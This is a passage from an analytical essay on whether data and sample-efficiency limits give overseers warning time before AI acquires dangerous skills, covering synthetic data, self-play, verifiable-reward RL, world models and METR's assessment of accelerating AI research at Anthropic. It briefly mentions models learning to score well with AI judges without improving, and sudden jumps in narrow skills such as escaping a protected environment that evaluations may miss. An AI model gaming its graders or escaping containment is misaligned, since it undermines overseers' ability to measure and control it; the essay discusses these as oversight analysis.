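Yet in the smallest run by Yang and colleagues, the model improved when generated text made up 37.5% of its training, probably because that text replaced something worse. Generated text is usually less useful than fresh human text but more useful than training on the same page for the twentieth time. Synthetic data could therefore harm the model of a company with plenty of good text, but it would help a company that had run out.

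Model collapse is a weak reason to expect more warning time, because the main remedy is to keep the human data, which companies already have on their servers.

### Above the best human work

In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson describes a different limit, the "human-quality ceiling", which is roughly the best data developers can easily get from experts or from things people have built. Below this ceiling, developers can improve their data by drawing on existing human skill. They can filter out poor text, turn real software into exercises, or hire experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from.

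Above the ceiling, an AI has to construct better examples than any it has seen. It could spend a long time thinking about a problem and then train on the result, so that the next version reaches the same quality faster. It could also set problems that no person has solved but whose solutions a program can check. Davidson expects both to work, but to take more compute.

Davidson argues that having to construct data would slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken eight, four and two months. If constructing the data makes each take 50% longer, they take twelve, six and three. The total rises from 14 months to 21, but each step still takes half as long as the one before. This depends on the percentage slowdown staying about the same. If answers get harder to check as they move further beyond human understanding, the slowdown could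 grow with each step and cancel the acceleration. Davidson's main evidence that the effect is small is that data in many fields has already come close to the ceiling, plausibly without slowing progress there.

Data that a strong model writes for a weaker one has a related limit. Yang and colleagues cite results in which such data was up to seven times as effective as real data, but the weaker model's progress soon levelled off near the stronger model's ability.

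The ceiling may be too high to help overseers much, because training data at the level of the best human specialists is still below it. An AI that could break into computer networks as well as those specialists would already be dangerous, since a company or a thief could run thousands of copies of it.

### What a model cannot make up

A more basic objection from sceptics in Transformer is that models don't understand messy real situations well enough to write realistic data about them, and won't until they have that data.

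An experiment in Yang's dissertation helps show how far this objection applies. Yang started with a small collection of articles totaling about a million tokens. A language model listed the people, places and ideas in each article and then wrote about how they were related, producing 455 million tokens. A second model trained on this text got steadily better at answering questions about the articles without having them in its input. Training on reworded versions of the articles helped much less.

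Yang models this as a network in which each known fact links two items. Generation can add a direct link between two items only if a chain of known links already connects them, so generated text can state only what the original articles already imply. Accuracy therefore rises quickly, then more slowly, and levels off at a maximum that the original articles determine.

The sceptics are therefore probably right about a skill like winning an election, because no collection of documents is enough to work out how voters will respond to a new message. A model could train on a million campaigns it had invented, but this would mostly reinforce its existing biases. Their case is weaker for software. A model can infer a lot about how a network product can fail from its manuals and source code, then check its guesses by running the product on a test machine. Laboratory work is in between, since a model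 can infer many of the steps from the literature but only an experiment can show whether they work.

In bootstrapped pretraining, too, the model still depended on people for its facts, because more human text made its generated documents more accurate. With 10 billion tokens of human text, 15.1% of the generated documents contained factual errors. With 50 billion, 8.7% did, compared with 1.8% of real documents.

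The shortage of experts that Peter McIntyre described to Transformer also limits the start of the process, though he thinks this could eventually change. An expert has to design the task and the checker, but models can then attempt the task millions of times, so the shortage delays the first good environment in a field much more than the practice that follows. Training on Yang's full pool of 59,000 questions brought no substantial gain over training on the 1,000 selected ones, which suggests that careful selection can also reduce the number of examples needed.

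### From contracts to compute

AI companies still buy a great deal of human expertise, and outsiders can see evidence of these purchases. The largest visible purchases are from Mercor, a company that hires lawyers, doctors, programmers and other professionals to produce training data. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91% of this came from developers of AI models, and Mercor paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. Forbes estimates that China's six largest AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

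These figures show how much developers spend on data, but not which skills they are buying. Even the people who do the work may not know. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a writer, identified as Katya, who joined several hundred others on a Mercor project to write questions for a chatbot and describe ideal answers. Managers called the customer only "the client" and did not explain what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she started. An investigator could interview many of the about 30,000 professionals who work through Mercor each week and still not learn which company was training which model to do what.

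Job advertisements are also ambiguous. Trajectory Labs looks for skilled attackers because it wants to train models to resist attacks, but a company with worse intentions would advertise for the same people. The advertisements will get harder to interpret as more businesses train their own models. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that companies can adapt an open model with a fraction of the resources that frontier developers need. Mercor, which Foody runs, now sells to these companies too.

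Purchased data may also contain less human work than it appears to. 虎嗅网 reports claims that some suppliers sell synthetic data with an expert's endorsement. Mercor is becoming more automated. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* that it bought a maker of training environments in July. Mercor also spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*.

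When a developer generates the data itself, even these traces mostly disappear, because there is no supplier to question and no advertisement to read. Transformer cites guesses that about 20% of AI companies' compute already goes into generating data, which would be worth billions of dollars a year at each company. An outsider who could see the electricity bill would still not learn much, because generating training data looks the same as serving customers.

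Generating data also shortens the delay, because it can cut the time needed to gather experience in each round from months to hours. Most of the remaining time goes to training, testing and fixing the checkers. A company that already had a good environment for practising attacks on software could complete many rounds before an outside evaluator's next scheduled test.

The market for human data has not shrunk so far. Osawa, in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to win more Chinese customers. Human and generated data are growing together, partly because experts build the tasks that models then practise on. But overseers should be careful when interpreting a future decline in this market. It could mean that developers were cutting back because of difficulties, or that their models had become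 good enough to replace the experts. In the second case, dangerous skills might arrive sooner while their most visible sign was disappearing.

Generated data can be easier for a company's own staff to inspect than bought data. They can usually learn what the data is meant to teach from the instructions for the generating model, and they can read or search the output. A safety team with access to both could notice that a new dataset teaches a dangerous skill before anyone trains on it, though it might have only a few hours to do so.

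## Self-play, checkable rewards and learned simulators

A model can learn something new from practice, whereas text it writes can only state what its sources already imply, because the result of an attempt depends on the game, the program or the world as well as on what the model has already learned.

### Nineteen million games in four hours

DeepMind's program AlphaZero began with random parameters and the rules of chess. It taught itself to play by repeating three steps, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

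The first step is search. A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability *p* for each legal move and an estimate *v* of the final result. The program then explores 800 continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet explored much. The moves it ends up exploring most are usually better than the network's first guesses. The second step is play. The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, which gives the result *z* a value of +1, 0 or −1. The third step is the update, which adjusts the network to reduce

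(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π × log *p*

where the sum runs over the legal moves and π is the share of the search that went to each move. (There is also a small penalty for large parameters.) Reducing the first term makes the network better at predicting who will win. Reducing the second makes its first guesses more like the moves it would find by searching, so the next search starts from a better place.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours on 5,000 of Google's chips. After four hours, or about 19 million games, it passed Stockfish, a champion chess program that was already far stronger than any person. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, roughly a hundredth of those 19 million. The final version played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest.

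AlphaZero therefore learned very little from each game, but it still went from random moves to superhuman play in four hours. Anyone who wanted to study weaker versions could have saved as many intermediate ones as they liked, but they would have had only those four hours to act on what they found.

The program did have two advantages that most learners lack. It knew the rules perfectly, so it explored only continuations that could really happen. It also had to learn only one game, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, so an overseer would at least have known which skill to expect.

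### Scoring attempts against one another

A language model has no opponent to beat when it solves an equation or repairs a program, so developers give it tasks whose answers a computer can check. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes how this works for a model with about a trillion parameters. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and attempt *i* receives a reward *R*ᵢ, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

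*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely, without anyone having to show the model how to solve the problem. If four of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A* is +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one.

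If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, or all succeed, each one's score equals the group's average and the model learns nothing. Microsoft AI therefore has the model make a few attempts at each problem first, and drops problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

The method uses many practice attempts. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) gave their models 48 problems at a time, with 16 attempts at each. One update could therefore use 768 attempts and more than nine million tokens of reasoning, but the only feedback the algorithm received was whether each attempt was right or wrong.

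### A hundredth of a bit

The amount that a verdict can teach depends on how predictable it is. An essay on Patel's website, *bits per sample*, measures this with a standard formula. If a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts, the result of one attempt carries at most

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. At *p* = 1/2 this is exactly 1. At *p* = 1/1,000 it is 0.011, because the answer is almost certain to be "no". The figure for one success in eight comes from *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), and the others follow from the same formula.

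| Share of attempts that succeed | Most information per attempt | Chance of any success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 8 | 0.54 bits | 88% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 bits | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 bits | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002 bits | 0.002% |

A model that sees the correct answer instead of a verdict learns −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is its chance of success. At one success in 1,000 that is about 10 bits, nearly 900 times as much as a verdict gives on average. A verdict is most informative when the chance of success is near a half, which helps explain why self-play was so productive in games. An opponent of equal strength keeps the chance of winning near a half, however strong the player becomes.

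The formula suggests that progress on a hard task could be very slow for a long time and then fast. Suppose that each success multiplies a model's odds of succeeding by 1.01 and that failures teach it nothing. Going from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 takes about 91,000 attempts, because successes are so rare. Reaching one in ten takes another 9,300, and reaching nine in ten takes only 1,300 more. Almost 99% of the attempts come before the model's success rate reaches one in ten. Real algorithms learn faster than this, since they make bigger updates after rare successes and also learn from failures, but they are still slowed down when successes are rare.

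An evaluator who gave such a model 100 attempts at the start would see no success nine times out of ten. The evaluator would probably conclude, correctly, that the model lacked the skill, but would learn little about how close the model was to acquiring it.

### Flat for 450 steps

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found this pattern in an experiment based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a new programming language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions. They then chose a type of puzzle that an open model with four billion parameters could not solve in 128 attempts.

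Training with a pass-or-fail reward failed at first because no attempt ever passed. The researchers then gave partial credit for each robot tape that a factory handled correctly. The partial scores rose for about 100 training steps and then levelled off, with hardly any complete solutions. After the researchers switched back to pass or fail, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%. In a second experiment, the model had to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, and its success rate jumped from almost nothing to about 70% near step 200.

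Partial-credit scores would have given overseers an early sign of success in the first experiment, but they are not reliable. On a harder type of factory puzzle, the scores also rose and levelled off, yet the model never learned to solve any puzzle completely. Overseers could not have told from the scores which of the two models was about to succeed.

Four hundred and fifty steps may also pass quickly. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues, on a model twice the size, took 100,000 chip-hours for 7,400 steps. At that rate, a company with a hundred chips would get through the flat stretch in about two and a half days. A frontier model would need far more chips, which frontier companies have.

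Whether progress comes in jumps depends partly on the mix of problems. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, trained models to multiply numbers of various lengths. When the lengths rose in small steps, the models improved steadily, because learning the short problems first helped them with slightly longer ones. When the gaps between lengths were big, performance on the harder problems stayed near zero for a long time and then either jumped or never improved. The paper's mathematical analysis of a simplified network gives the same two patterns.

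This is mildly good news for overseers, because flat stretches waste compute, which gives developers a commercial reason to fill the gaps with problems of intermediate difficulty. But they can't always do so. Sun and colleagues tried two sets of intermediate puzzles that were about equally hard. After training on one set, the model mastered the target puzzles almost completely, while the other set hardly helped.

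### The first half predicted the second

There is also good evidence that RL is predictable. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on RL runs and found that the pass rate *R* follows an S-shaped curve as compute *C* grows:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. When fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of the paper's largest run, this curve closely predicted the next 50,000. A company that can do this knows roughly how good the model will be well before a run ends, and it could share the forecast with its overseers.

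The two findings are compatible, because Khatri and colleagues measured the average over 1,000 mathematics problems. If a model learns to solve each problem suddenly, but at different times, the average still rises smoothly. Khatri and colleagues also left about the first 1,500 chip-hours out of most of their fits, because the early results made the curves less stable. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the average of five tests was smoother than some of the individual tests, and it warns that a good fit to the average does not make each test predictable. An S-shaped curve and a straight line (with compute on a logarithmic scale) fitted those results about equally well, although the straight line keeps rising and the S-curve levels off.

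So the forecasts are useful for broad abilities such as mathematics or programming, where a score combines hundreds of skills. But overseers often worry about much narrower skills, such as escaping one kind of protected environment. A model could go from almost never succeeding at such a skill to almost always succeeding while its average score moved by a fraction of a point. Sun and colleagues recommend separately tracking the problems that a model never solves, and the same advice would apply to tests of dangerous skills.

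### A thousand to a million times less information

In a 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord extended the argument to include the compute used by each attempt. During most of pretraining, a model can gain about three bits of information from every token. In RL, a long chain of reasoning may run to 10,000 tokens before the model receives a single right-or-wrong result. That result provides at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token, and a long software task may take a million tokens. Ord concluded that the shift from pretraining to RL had cut the information available per unit of compute by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

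Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* also compares OpenAI's reasoning models with one another. Developers typically had to increase RL compute 10,000-fold to match the improvement from giving a model 100 times as much compute when it answers. Ord expected such increases to become impractical soon. If so, progress through RL would slow down and overseers would have more time. But low efficiency alone does not imply a slowdown. If RL always needs 10,000 times as much compute as some other method, its improvement starts later but is not necessarily slower.

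Ord lists reasons to be careful with the calculation. It gives only an upper limit on what a model could learn, partial credit can supply more than one bit, and much of what pretraining teaches is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) develops the last point. Its author, a machine-learning researcher, at first agreed with Ord but could not reconcile the argument with the results. RL often takes a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within a few hundred to a few thousand steps, and ten steps can be enough for a strong gain. With 768 attempts per step, ten steps provide at most 7,680 bits, less than a kilobyte. The essay argues that so little information can be enough because nearly all of it concerns success at the task, whereas most of what a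 model gets from predicting text does not.

The same essay acknowledges that so few bits cannot teach a model something far from what it already knows. RL could never teach a model English from scratch, because RL works only if the model already succeeds occasionally. Early game-playing programs needed millions of hours because they had to learn everything, including how to see, from wins and losses.

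Some researchers think RL only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Sun and colleagues describe studies in which the original model, given enough attempts, solved at least as many problems as the RL-trained version. If that were always true, overseers could test for a dangerous skill early by giving a model thousands of attempts at the task before its RL training, and a single success would show that the skill was within reach. The factory puzzles are a counterexample, at least for a test of 128 attempts. The test is still worth running because a success would be strong evidence, but repeated failures should not reassure overseers much.

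Ord draws a different conclusion from the shortage of bits, that RL makes models deep but narrow. Pretraining on a wide range of human writing gave earlier models abilities that surprised even the companies releasing them. He expects fewer such surprises from RL, because its gains should stay close to the tasks that developers chose. If so, a list of a model's training tasks would be a fairly good guide to which dangerous abilities it might develop. But Ord also notes that a system trained with RL can improve through the whole range of human ability without slowing down, as happened in Go and some Atari games. Models that mostly imitate people tend to improve more slowly near the top of that range, which would give overseers time to study them at that level.

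The cost of this practice is unlikely to deter developers. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel points out that companies can spread the cost of teaching a skill over billions of later sessions. A human student who needed as much practice could never earn back the cost.

### Problems that nobody wrote

People still write most of the tasks that models practise on. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model without human-written tasks. One language model both sets the problems and solves them, and an ordinary program that runs Python code checks the results. Each problem involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. The model sees two of the three and has to work out the third, which may be the output, an input that would produce the given output, or the program (from several input-output examples).

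To keep the problems at a useful level, the system also rewards the model for setting them well. If the model's own attempts at a problem succeed at an average rate *r*, the reward for having set it is

1 − *r*, or 0 if *r* is 0 or 1

The reward is 0.875 for a problem that the model solves once in eight attempts, and zero for one that it always or never solves. It is highest for problems the model can only just solve. These are somewhat harder than problems the model solves half the time, for which a verdict carries the most information.

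The method worked better with larger models. Programming models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on tests of coding and mathematics. The smallest levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the other two were still improving. The system also outscored earlier systems trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. "Zero data" is slightly misleading, because every model had already gone through ordinary pretraining on human text, but the extra practice needed no contractors or purchased tasks.

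These gains are modest compared with AlphaZero's. In chess, a stronger opponent automatically poses harder problems, and those problems are always relevant to winning. But a harder puzzle about a short program is not necessarily more useful, and the reward does not favour the skills a working programmer needs.

How well these systems learn also depends on how their answers are checked. R-Zero, a similar system from 2025, sets itself mathematics problems and treats its own most common answer as correct. Over three rounds the problems got harder and the share of these answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%, so the system was increasingly training on its own mistakes. Absolute Zero avoids this because it checks answers by running code, which gives the right result however hard the problem is. A developer who wanted to train a model to attack software would have the same kind of checker.

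### Two hours of Atari and none of Minecraft

Where real attempts are slow or expensive, a system can first learn a world model, a simulator that predicts what each action will lead to, and then practise inside it. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues described in 2024, does this for 26 Atari games. From 100,000 steps in each game, or about two hours of play, it learns to predict what its actions will do. It uses these predictions to plan its moves, and keeps going back over its old games as its model improves.

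Such systems are usually scored on a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester is 1. EfficientZero V2 averages 2.43, with a median of 1.29. Its average after two hours is therefore above the human tester's, but it loses to the tester on 11 of the 26 games. Extremely high scores on a few games raise the average. The system tends to do badly where points are rare and finding any takes long exploration. People can guess that a key opens a door, as they did in the game that Dubey and colleagues built, but a system that starts from nothing has to discover this by chance.

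Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) learned to play Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and build tools from them, without practising in the real game. The researchers trained a world model on about 2,500 hours of recorded play, and the system then practised inside that model. When tested in the real game, it became the first system to obtain diamonds after learning from recordings alone. Getting a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred, but it still did better than an earlier system that had used 100 times as much data. Training required records of which keys the players had pressed for only about 100 of the 2,500 hours. The rest could have been ordinary video, which is abundant online.

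Steven Byrnes objects to describing such systems as efficient learners. He argues that even if AlphaZero had needed only 100 real games to work out the rules and had imagined the other 40 million, all 40 million would still be an important fact about how it learns. He also rejects the comparison with people who rehearse things in their heads, because people take in little else while lost in thought. Their rehearsal therefore uses up part of a limited lifetime of experience instead of adding to it.

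Byrnes is right if the question is how today's algorithms compare with the brain. But imagined practice affects warning time very differently from real practice. Only the 100 real games would have to happen at the speed of the world, where somebody might see them, while the other 40 million would need only compute. Byrnes accepts that these methods help someone with plenty of compute and little data, which describes an AI company well.

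A world model's errors add up over a sequence of predictions. If each predicted step is right 99% of the time, a sequence of 100 steps is entirely right only 37% of the time. Training makes this worse, because a system that searches for high scores will also find the places where the simulator is wrong. Waymo trains its cars on billions of simulated miles, but they have still driven into closed lanes. Nobody has yet built a world model that covers as many subjects as a language model.

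### Tasks with no answer key

All of these methods need either an easy way to check an attempt or an accurate simulator to make it in. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe the consequence for current models, a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will change much more slowly and so set the pace of its effects.

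The gap supports Tom Reed's argument that skills outside programming need slow practice in the real economy. If a court's ruling is the only real test of a legal strategy, a model gets one verdict after a year or two, and by Ord's reasoning that verdict provides at most one bit of information.

How long the gap lasts depends on whether developers can find substitutes for a definite answer, and they already use some. Microsoft AI uses AI judges and trained scoring models to grade attempts that no program can check. Sun and colleagues suggest that detailed marking schemes and step-by-step checks could extend their results from coding to science. A model can learn to get high scores from such judges without getting better at the task, which is partly why Zhao and colleagues chose to run real code. But an imperfect judge can still help a model improve if it scores better work higher often enough.

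Among dangerous skills, persuasion would probably benefit most from substitutes for real-world data. A developer could have one model try to persuade another model playing a voter or an employee, and run millions of these conversations a day. Whether the learned skill would work on real people depends on how closely the second model resembles them, which chatbot companies could check against their many real conversations.

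## Whether AI research could produce a learner that needs little data

In-context learning, synthetic data and simulated practice all let a company get by with a learner that needs a lot of experience. A learner that needed as little experience as a person does would make most of these methods unnecessary. It would shrink *D* for nearly every skill at once, and the first premise of the hopeful argument, that a dangerous skill takes a large amount of experience to learn, would no longer hold.

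People who think AI research could quickly produce a learner that needs little data mostly describe one of two scenarios, which would give overseers very different amounts of warning. In the first, AI systems take over AI research and invent the learner. In the second, a few researchers discover a method close to the brain's, and large language models become obsolete.

### Matching human researchers while still learning slowly

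Davidson starts his essay for Forethought by conceding much of the sceptics' case. He expects AI to need much more data than people do until it matches them at AI research, a point he calls AI-human parity, and for some time afterwards. A company reaches parity when its AIs alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers would without any AI developed after 2020. AI can reach parity despite needing more data because it runs in many copies, thinks fast, and has trained on millions of human-written pages about machine learning.

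Davidson guesses that at parity, people and AIs together would achieve perhaps ten times as much as people alone, because they are good at different things. Software would then improve much faster while the hardware stayed nearly the same. He argues that this doesn't require a growing supply of data, because software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data across experiments.

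At some point in this explosion, the AI researchers would produce a learner at least as efficient as a person. Davidson sees four ways to do it: better training algorithms, in-context learning that builds on internal "thoughts" instead of words, synthetic data that stretches a small amount of real data, and a massive parallel search for something entirely new. He expects some combination to work, but he is unsure whether better training algorithms would be enough alone, since nobody knows how much more efficient training has become.

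The last step is from digital tasks to the rest of the economy. Davidson accepts sceptics' common objection that trained networks generalise badly, but learning methods can still work across domains. AlphaZero's algorithm could train one network for chess and another for Go, and the transformer, designed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved on the savanna and can cope with string theory. A method that AIs develop inside a data centre should therefore also work on outside jobs once it has some data from them. Recording people at work could supply that data within months.

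The distinction between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it is sound and answers the usual objection. But the examples are not enough to support the forecast. AlphaZero's algorithm transferred easily to games with known rules and a clear winner, but hardly at all to driving. EfficientZero V2 still scores below a human tester on many Atari games. An algorithm that can learn in a new field may still learn much more slowly there than a person would.

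At the pace implied by Patel and Han's experiment, closing a thousandfold gap in sample efficiency would take sixty years. Ten times the research would cut this to six years at best. To close the gap in a year or so, research would have to keep accelerating after parity, as Davidson expects, or the AIs would have to find an idea much better than the usual ones. Past progress may also be a poor guide, since developers had little reason to save data.

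### The paradigm tax

An AI that reaches parity with human researchers will have learned much of its skill from what people wrote about current methods, but it won't have such material for the methods it invents. Davidson calls this handicap a "paradigm tax". If the AI designs a better programming language, it won't have billions of lines of human code to learn from. If it reorganises how research is done, training in the old practice environments will give it outdated habits. AI could therefore speed up research for a while and then fall back below human level at using its own inventions.

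Suppose a new network design would make research 40% more productive, but the AIs understand it so poorly that they get 25% less done with it. The net gain is only 5%, since 1.4 × 0.75 = 1.05. A company would still adopt the design, but progress would be much slower than if the AIs understood it well. If the AIs got more than about 29% less done, the company would do better to keep its existing design and would get none of the benefit.

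AIs that need a lot of data to learn about each new invention can generate a large and varied set of explanations, programs and worked examples, which takes compute. They can also get better at learning from a few documents, which would remove the need for the extra data. This is somewhat circular, because the AIs need the most extra data while they learn inefficiently, and the best remedy is the efficient learner they are trying to invent. Partial progress would still help, since each improvement in learning makes the next invention easier to master.

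Davidson also expects some delay once training data has to exceed the best human work. Even with both problems, he would be surprised if a shortage of data made the explosion take more than twice as long. This is a judgement rather than a calculation. If he is right and the explosion would otherwise take a year, the need for data gives overseers at most about one extra year.

Davidson is less confident about the period before parity. Companies have abundant code to train on but few records of good research judgement, such as knowing which experiment is worth running. If skills learned through RL on one part of the work don't carry over to the others, companies may have to build data for most of what AI researchers do, which he thinks could delay automation significantly. A delay at this stage would probably help overseers more than the same delay later, because they would have longer to study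 systems that were not yet improving themselves.

### Why the explosion might fizzle

Many models of a software intelligence explosion depend on one number:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If *r* is above 1, each improvement in software produces enough extra research to make the next one come sooner. In the simplest case, where the amount of research is proportional to the quality of the software, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. This factor is 0.89 at *r* = 1.2, so progress accelerates, and 1.08 at *r* = 0.9, so progress slows.

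Some algorithms save a lot of compute only in very large training runs. Compute has grown quickly in recent years, which has made them look better and better. Compute would hardly grow during a software explosion, so past estimates of *r* may be too high. In September, Davidson wrote that this problem "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

By November he was less worried. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) works through an example with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 calculations and, a year later, a better one with 3 × 10^25. Its old algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the new ones appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company uses the new algorithms to train a model with only the first year's 10^25 calculations, the old ones could match it with 2.5 × 10^25, so the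 new ones are 2.5 times as efficient at that scale.

On a logarithmic scale, that correction reduces the growth rate by about a quarter. An *r* of 1.2 would become 0.91, and the explosion would die out. Davidson thinks the true correction is much smaller, because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, before compute has grown much. This is a guess about their methods, and he asks them to publish the figures. Until they do, outsiders have little basis for saying whether *r* is above or below 1.

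### Could the AIs recognise a better learner?

Reed doubts that AI researchers confined to a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms was better. They would have to try both on a set of problems, and he thinks they would lack a set that was real and varied enough, which evolution had. Without it, the AIs might produce algorithms that kept improving only on the company's own tests. This would be an example of Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target), which gave Reed's essay its title.

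Davidson draws the opposite lesson from evolution. Humans can learn algebra even though natural selection did not select for that ability, so a company could do better by deliberately testing whether learning methods transfer to new kinds of task. He suggests developing a method on coding and mathematics, then trying it on the game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and a government office's IT systems. The AIs would keep only the methods that transferred, and would check them on a few tasks in the physical world.

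This answer seems good for software. Those tests are varied, and AI research is real work that a company can observe in full. The answer is weaker for skills that involve opponents or the public, because an accounting program doesn't change its behaviour to defeat the learner, as an opponent might. Companies could run a version of the test today by checking whether the training methods that reduce the data needed for code also reduce it for unfamiliar office software. If they do, Davidson's case gets stronger, and if they don't, Reed's does.

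Reed also told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be weak at coming up with new paradigms. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes the companies' plan as automating AI research first and then having the automated researchers fix sample efficiency. He leaves open whether systems that lack human-like learning can solve the research problems involved in achieving it.

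AIs with original ideas would still have to test them. A program can often check a piece of code in moments, but the only way to check a learning algorithm is to train a model with it. Small training runs need little compute but can give misleading results, because some methods work only at scale, and large runs can take months. Even an inventive automated researcher might therefore be slow to find out which of its ideas worked.

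### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The best public evidence that AI already speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's index, which combines many tests, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's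 earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. Readers cannot check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

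Several commentators took the report as a sign that very little time is left. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI that fully automates its own improvement, and also calls the extrapolation naive. Research speed would keep doubling only with the kind of feedback that *r* describes, and METR's figures cover too short a period to measure that feedback.

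The report is even less informative about sample efficiency. An index of test scores rises when a model learns more from the same data, but also when the company gives the model more data or practice. In the notation of Tucker and colleagues, the index doesn't distinguish an improvement in *g* from growth in *d*. Automated researchers are well suited to filtering text and building practice environments, both of which increase the supply of good data. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where practice is easiest to provide. Anthropic's models could have improved twice as fast without learning any more from each example. To find out whether sample efficiency improved, the company would have to train models with the old and new methods, using the same data and compute, and compare the results.

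The acceleration still shortens warning time. If progress towards a dangerous skill also doubled in speed, a sign that used to appear a year ahead would appear six months ahead, however inefficient the learner. Companies may also be slow to announce that they have passed their own warning signs. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In a securities filing in early November, more than three months later, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that the company had already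 crossed it.

### A brain on a gaming card

Byrnes doesn't expect language models to reach superintelligence, with or without automated research. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that they lack a fairly simple learning method that the human brain has. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he believes that it starts out random and learns nearly everything during life. Evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets without any change to the brain's design.

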